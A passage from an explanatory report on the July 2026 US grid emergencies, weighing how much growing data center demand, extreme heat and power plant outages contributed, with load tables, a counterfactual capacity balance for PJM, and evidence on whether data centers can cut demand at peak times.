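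Supporters can reply that obtaining an order early is good planning. PJM had to prepare before it knew whether the shortage would be severe, and waiting until EEA 3 could have left too little time to contact customers. Frequent orders are therefore weaker evidence of a failing grid than frequent use of them would be, though they still suggest that PJM expects to need the option regularly.

### What the orders reveal about data centers

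Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders confirm that data centers are significantly increasing electricity demand. He nevertheless called the orders "probably a win-win", because data centers could help prevent blackouts and avoid the bad publicity that would follow.

The Department of Energy made a similar connection in its 3 July order, describing data centers as a new and growing source of demand. But an order is not by itself evidence that data centers caused a particular shortage. SPP received one after its western emergency, though neither SPP nor the local utility blamed data centers for that emergency. An operator may turn to data centers simply because they are large, relatively few, and have their own generators.

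Junbo Zhao, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, said backup generators were not a long-term solution. He called for more generation, better technology for managing congested lines, and closer coordination between data centers and grid operators.

PJM has proposed a registry of large customers that would record each customer's location and whether it has brought its own power supply to the grid. If a customer had not, PJM could require it to use backup generators or reduce its demand in an emergency. The registry would give PJM some of the information it lacked in January and make large customers' obligations clearer before the next heat wave.

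## How data center demand adds to air-conditioning peaks

Data centers use power day and night, so on a hot afternoon their demand adds to the air-conditioning peak. In PJM they used at least 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak, and a forecast for 2026 was about 12 GW. That growth worsened the shortage of 2 July 2026, but extreme heat and failed power plants each had a larger effect. There is much less evidence that data centers contributed to the July emergencies in MISO and SPP.

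### A steady 5 GW on a hot day

Load on a summer day has three main parts. Ordinary demand from homes, shops and factories rises in the morning and falls at night. Cooling demand follows the temperature. Data center demand stays nearly level. The table gives invented figures for one hot day on a mid-sized grid.

| Hour beginning | Ordinary demand (GW) | Cooling (GW) | Load without data centers (GW) | Load with 5 GW of data centers (GW) |
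|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 50 | 10 | 60 | 65 |
| 1 p.m. | 66 | 23 | 89 | 94 |
| 2 p.m. | 66 | 26 | 92 | 97 |
| 3 p.m. | 66 | 29 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 p.m. | 67 | 31 | 98 | 103 |
| 5 p.m. | 68 | 32 | 100 | 105 |
| 6 p.m. | 68 | 31 | 99 | 104 |
| 7 p.m. | 67 | 29 | 96 | 101 |
| 8 p.m. | 66 | 26 | 92 | 97 |
| 9 p.m. | 65 | 23 | 88 | 93 |

The data centers raise the 5 p.m. peak from 100 to 105 GW and the overnight minimum from 60 to 65 GW. Suppose this grid's ordinary power plants can serve 98 GW, and the operator has to use demand response or batteries for anything above that. Load exceeds this limit for two hours without the data centers, by a total of 3 GWh, and for five hours with them, by 23 GWh. The 5% higher peak therefore requires nearly eight times as much from batteries and demand response, which is hard to sustain because batteries run down and customers tire of cutting back.

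For the operator, more air conditioning would have almost the same effect in those hours. If cooling demand were 5 GW higher at 5 p.m., and higher by the same percentage at other times, load would again exceed 98 GW for five hours, by a total of about 22 GWh.

At 4 a.m., the extra air conditioning adds only 1.6 GW, while the data centers still add 5 GW. They add the same amount on a mild October day, when plant owners want to take equipment out of service for repairs. This may be one reason the standards body NERC found risks growing in spring and autumn, even as its summer outlook improved (Utility Dive, 2026).

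Axios reported that climate change is lengthening periods of extreme heat while data centers and electrification add new demand for electricity, so parts of the grid must carry heavier loads for longer.

### How constant is data center demand?

An AI data center's power demand can swing widely within seconds. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg News article published on 6 August, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. When a new AI model is being trained, huge numbers of processors work in unison, so their power use rises and falls together. One executive told Malik that half the demand of a 1 GW data center can switch off and on every few seconds. Another said that demand can briefly reach 1.5 times a facility's design capacity.

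These swings have damaged generators, batteries and cooling systems at data centers. Malik reported that they could also destabilize the wider grid, because fluctuating demand can set off oscillations that harm equipment elsewhere.

Rapid swings in a data center's demand affect the hourly peak much less than they affect second-to-second balancing. If a data center alternates between 500 and 1,000 MW every few seconds, spending equal time at each, it averages 750 MW over the hour. The grid operator needs 750 MW of supply to meet that average, plus fast reserves and batteries to handle the swings. Separate data centers are also unlikely to swing in step, so their combined demand should be smoother than that of any one site.

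Some data center operators keep their power demand steadier by running pointless calculations between bursts of useful work. This wastes electricity, including on days when the grid is short of it.

A data center's hourly demand rises in hot weather because removing the heat from its computers takes more power. The industry measures the extra power with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computers. According to i-SCOOP, a technology website, Germany requires data centers opened after July 2026 to reach a ratio of 1.2 and existing sites to reach 1.3 by 2030.

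At a ratio of 1.2, about 0.8 GW of a 5 GW load goes to cooling and other overhead. If that overhead rose by 50% on a hot afternoon, total demand would reach about 5.4 GW, or nearly 5.6 GW at a ratio of 1.3. The 50% rise is an assumption, and real sites differ in climate and cooling method. Under that assumption, treating data center demand as constant would understate its contribution to a summer peak by perhaps a tenth.

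Breakdowns reduce the demand that data centers add. Owners plan for their data centers to run all year, but a person who works on financing them told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time. New sites also draw less power at first because they fill up gradually. FactSet (2026) found that the 400 MW of new load near OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was a third of what the developers planned there.

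Data center demand is nearly constant from hour to hour, but it can change rapidly during a sudden disturbance. NERC studied more than 33 GW of operating data centers and judged about three-quarters of the computer models of their demand inadequate for predicting rapid changes, according to Malik. It then issued a rare level-three alert requiring large data centers to address the risks and respond by 3 August. Axios' *The grid's climate stress test* (2026) reports that in July Texas regulators approved standards requiring large data centers to disconnect in a controlled way during disturbances.

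### Measured load, forecasts and requests

Estimates of data center demand vary widely, partly because some measure the power customers used, some are forecasts that include sites that may open late, and others count connection requests for data centers that may never be built.

| Grid and period | MW | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, July 2025 peak | 8,167 | Measured load, with several zones missing |
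| PJM, 2025/26 | 7,927 | Forecast made in 2024 |
| PJM, 2026/27 | 11,993 | Forecast made in 2025 |
| PJM, 2028/29 | 21,470 | Forecast made in 2026 |
| ERCOT, July 2026 | 4,370 | Highest observed use by approved large loads |
| ERCOT, August 2026 | 9,456 | Large loads with approval to connect |
| ERCOT, August 2026 | About 474,000 | Requests to connect, about 90% of them from data centers |

The best measurements of data center demand come from PJM (2026), which compared its forecasts for summer 2025 with data from local utilities. Data centers in Dominion's zone used 5,563 MW, or 68% of the total. They used 1,726 MW in American Electric Power's zone, 623 MW in Commonwealth Edison's, and 255 MW in New Jersey's Public Service Electric & Gas zone. The total is a minimum, since several other zones supplied no historical data and PJM withheld the figure for one zone with a single large customer.

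The measured total was about 6% above the 7,735 MW PJM had forecast, largely because data centers in Dominion used nearly 600 MW more than expected. PJM's forecasts have therefore not always been too high, although demand is easier to forecast for the next summer than for the next decade.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, reports PJM's forecasts by planning year. The 2026/27 planning year begins in June, so its forecast covers the summer of 2026. That forecast implies that data center load would grow by about 3.8 GW from the level measured in July 2025. FactSet reported that PJM expects its peak to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible for about 30 GW of that.

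Total demand provides a rough check on the 3.8 GW figure. From the start of 2026 to 6 July, PJM's load averaged 94,068 MW, 2,663 MW more than in the same part of 2025. Monitoring Analytics found that load rose by 2,923 MW in off-peak hours and 2,274 MW in peak hours. Growth in air conditioning alone would normally raise load more in the daytime, so this pattern fits steady new demand better.

If other demand was flat, data centers probably added closer to 3 GW than 4 GW over the year. This estimate is uncertain because January's severe storm also raised demand at night and rooftop solar lowers the daytime load on the grid.

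The ERCOT figures cover large customers of all kinds, including cryptocurrency miners. The 4,370 MW in use equaled 4.8% of the July record, but these customers' use may not have peaked in the same hour that the record was set. The 4,370 MW figure also leaves out older data centers that did not go through the approval process for large loads.

No comparable measurement exists for MISO. Its summer peaks have barely changed since 2024, so any growth in data center demand was either too small to raise them much or offset by milder weather and lower demand elsewhere.

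### How much of the strain in PJM came from data centers?

*Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026) reported on 1 July that PJM expected a peak of about 166 GW the next day, compared with the 156 GW it had forecast for the summer. PJM spokesperson Daniel Lockwood attributed the high estimate to hot temperatures.

Heat almost certainly explains the gap between the peak and PJM's May forecast. The forecast already included the data centers PJM expected to be running by summer, and they could not have added another 10 GW in eight weeks. But data centers had raised the forecast itself, which used up some of the margin PJM kept for very hot days. Comparing the peak with the forecast leaves out that effect.

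Another approach is to recalculate PJM's rough balance for the 2 July peak, changing one condition at a time. Before demand response, load and outages together exceeded PJM's installed capacity by about 6.3 GW.

| Change to conditions on 2 July | Capacity left before demand response (GW) |
|---|---|
| None | −6.3 |
| No data center growth since July 2025 | −2.5 |
| Outages at their usual summer level | −0.7 |
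| Both of the above | +3.1 |
| Load at PJM's expected summer peak | +5.5 |
| No data centers at all | +1.9 to +5.7 |

The second row uses the full 3.8 GW of forecast growth, so it probably overstates the effect. Even so, PJM would have needed some demand response. The excess outages, about 5.6 GW at the peak, made a larger difference, and typical summer weather would have made the largest of the three.

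Without any data centers, there would also have been no shortfall. The last row subtracts between 8.2 GW, the data center load measured in 2025, and 12 GW, the load forecast for 2026. Both figures are larger than the 6.1 GW of demand response PJM expected to receive on 2 July.

Data centers account for a minority of what made 2 July worse than an ordinary peak day, but without any data center demand, PJM might have avoided the emergency. The effects can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%, because a shortage has a threshold and any one of several changes could have kept PJM above it.

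Data center growth may also have pushed PJM's peak above its 2006 record. Without 3.8 GW of growth, the estimated peak would have been about 164.4 GW, roughly 1.2 GW below the figure PJM usually gives for that record. If the growth was smaller, as average load suggests, the peak without it would have been almost level with the record.

The local shortage is easier to connect to data centers. More than two-thirds of their measured load was in Dominion's zone, which receives power through the overloaded lines into Virginia, so this load increased the area's need for imported power.

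Dominion's data centers used 5.6 GW in July 2025, which is strong evidence that they contributed to the area's transmission problem a year later. Power plant failures in the east also contributed. Calculating how much each contributed would require knowing the flow on each line and the location of each failed plant.

### What a proper counterfactual would need

The rough balance assumes that PJM would have had the same power plants with or without data centers, but expected demand affects supply. PJM holds auctions in which it pays plants to be available in a future year. Higher expected demand raises the price, which encourages owners to build new plants and keep old ones open.

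Monitoring Analytics attributed $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the charges in PJM's last four capacity auctions to data centers. It also calculated that without their effect on capacity payments, wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per MWh in the first half of 2026 instead of $114.50. With less demand and lower payments, some plants that ran on 2 July might have closed or never been built. The last row of the table therefore probably overstates how much spare capacity PJM would have had.

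Utility Dive reported that the auction for 2026/27 fell about 210 MW short of the amount PJM wanted for its reserve margin. That shortfall can't explain much of the July emergency, because it is small compared with the 5.6 GW of excess outages. It grew to about 6,520 MW in the auction for the following year.

A better estimate for 2 July would start with hourly measurements for every large data center, including those in zones that did not report in 2025. It would subtract any cuts data centers were already making through demand response, to avoid counting the same megawatts twice. A grid model could then recalculate plant output, exports, reserves and line flows for each hour, first with the actual power plants and then with the plants that would probably have existed if demand had been lower.

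An estimate of how much data centers add to peak demand also depends on the starting year. Removing only the data centers added since 2025 measures the effect of recent growth. For a policymaker deciding how fast to connect new sites, this is more useful than removing all of them, which describes a region with a very different economy.

### Other grids in July

MISO cited higher load than forecast as one reason for its 15 July emergency. Data centers could have been part of that load, but their steady demand is easier to predict a day ahead than air conditioning, so a large forecast error on one hot day is more likely to come from the weather or customers' response to it.

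There is also little sign that data centers caused the emergencies in SPP's western area. *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges* (Storrow, 2026) described data centers as a small but growing share of power use across SPP.

Texas set a load record in July without record heat. Michael Pickens, an analyst at S&P Global (2026), said this showed how much the grid had changed since the previous record in 2023. Consistent with that view, Mey (2026) found that average load in the week ending 22 August was 10% higher than in the highest week of summer 2025. Weather could account for part of this increase, but population growth alone is unlikely to have produced it in one year.

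PJM and Texas are both major areas of data center growth, Storrow noted, but Texas had far more solar power. PJM's hourly solar output peaked at 14.3 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics, less than half of what Texas solar farms reached on 22 July. Data center demand can therefore grow rapidly without causing an emergency if enough supply is added at the same time.

### Why forecasters expected a safer summer

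In May, before the July alerts, NERC's summer assessment found that every area had enough supply for a normal summer peak, according to a summary by WECC (2026), the reliability body for the western grid. Three areas faced an elevated risk, which FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, defines as possible shortfalls in extreme conditions. None was in the highest risk category, which NERC uses for areas that could run short even in normal conditions.

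The elevated-risk areas included New England and the Pacific Northwest. Utility Dive counted four areas of concern, down from six in 2025. Its count probably included the Far West zone of Texas, where the American Public Power Association said some customers could lose power even though the outlook for the state as a whole had improved.

The outlook was better partly because of new supply. The US grid had gained 58 GW of summer capacity, Utility Dive reported. *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* (2026), a fact sheet on a US Senate website, credited large additions of solar and batteries with moving MISO, SPP and ERCOT from elevated to normal risk.

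The other reason was that data centers were slow to connect to the grid. Bloomberg's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reported that major grids had lowered their summer forecasts because data centers and other large customers were connecting more slowly than expected. *Data center slowdown eases risks to summer grid* (Marshall, 2026) also reported that the delays had reduced the risk of power outages.

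Data centers used no more power, and possibly less, than operators had assumed in their plans a year earlier. This is good evidence that an unexpected surge in data centers did not cause the July emergencies.

The cuts to earlier forecasts are weaker evidence that data centers didn't matter, because demand was still growing. In a passage quoted by NAES (2026), a power plant services company, NERC put the combined expected peak more than 11 GW above its projections for summer 2025, compared with an increase of 10 GW the previous year. Slower connections reduced the growth that grids had to prepare for but didn't stop it.

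The ratings were also a poor guide to which grids would declare emergencies. MISO reached EEA 2 despite its new "normal" rating, while New England was rated elevated and had only a precautionary alert. PJM also reached EEA 2, although Wittenberg and Storrow reported that NERC had found its reserves sufficient for intense heat waves. SPP's rating is harder to judge because the July emergencies were in its western area, and NERC assesses the western grid separately.

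NERC's ratings concern the risk of running out of power, and these results are consistent with them because PJM and MISO did not have to cut off customers. A grid can avoid cutting off customers and still need demand response, emergency imports and public appeals. NERC's assessment also could not have predicted that so many plants would fail on a particular hot evening.

### Can data centers use less at the peak?

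If data centers could reduce their demand for a few hours a year, grids could serve more of them without building as much new supply. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much load could be added this way. They used hourly load from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which together serve about 95% of US peak load. They added a constant new load to each and cut it back whenever the total would have exceeded the area's past seasonal peak.

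| Share of the new load's yearly energy use cut | New load that could fit (GW) | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 2.5 |

At the 0.5% level, PJM could take 18 GW of new load, MISO 15 GW, and ERCOT and SPP 10 GW each. Power systems have this much room because they are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours and have spare capacity in most others. The same is true of the invented grid above. If its data centers shut down completely for five hours, load would again exceed 98 GW for only two hours, and the data centers could run normally for the rest of the day.

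The estimate is an upper bound on what the grid could accommodate, and it doesn't show that data centers would agree to the cuts. It leaves out transmission limits, which were the main problem in northern Virginia. It also assumes that a grid can always serve as much load as it did at its past peaks, which would have been risky to assume on 2 July because PJM had so many plants out of service.

The length of the cuts is another concern. PJM used demand response for about eight hours on 2 July and was at EEA 2 for 6 hours 45 minutes the next day, both several times the averages in the Duke study. An average can include some much longer events, but a data center that had planned for two-hour cuts might struggle with two such days in a row.

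A test in Phoenix, Arizona, suggests that shorter cuts are technically possible. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that a cluster of 256 AI processors in a data center there cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The test was part of a program on flexible data centers run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

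Software sorted the cluster's jobs by how much delay their users could accept, then slowed or paused the more flexible ones while protecting the rest. The operators did not need to switch to backup generators or install new batteries.

The main limitation is size. A cluster that small uses well under 1 MW, while the largest AI campuses will use more than 1,000 MW. A company training one model across a whole campus may have fewer jobs it can postpone, and slowing part of a training run can delay the rest. Data centers that answer users' requests in real time may also have little work they can put off on a busy weekday afternoon. But a company with many sites could move some work to a cooler region.

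If every data center in PJM matched the 25% cut, they would free between 2 and 3 GW, based on their total demand of 8.2 to 12 GW. That is one-third to one-half of the demand response PJM expected on 2 July. Much of the reduction would be in northern Virginia, where PJM most needed it. Some data centers may already take part in demand response, so the additional reduction could be smaller.

The cost of idle equipment may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Malik reported estimates of revenue lost to downtime ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars per minute. At $10,000 per minute, a three-hour shutdown would cost $1.8 million. Slowing a quarter of the work should cost much less, but a data center would still need a substantial payment, or a benefit such as faster connection to the grid, to make it worthwhile.

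Monitoring Analytics instead wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers don't share the cost. If that made power at peak times expensive enough, data centers would have a stronger reason to cut back.
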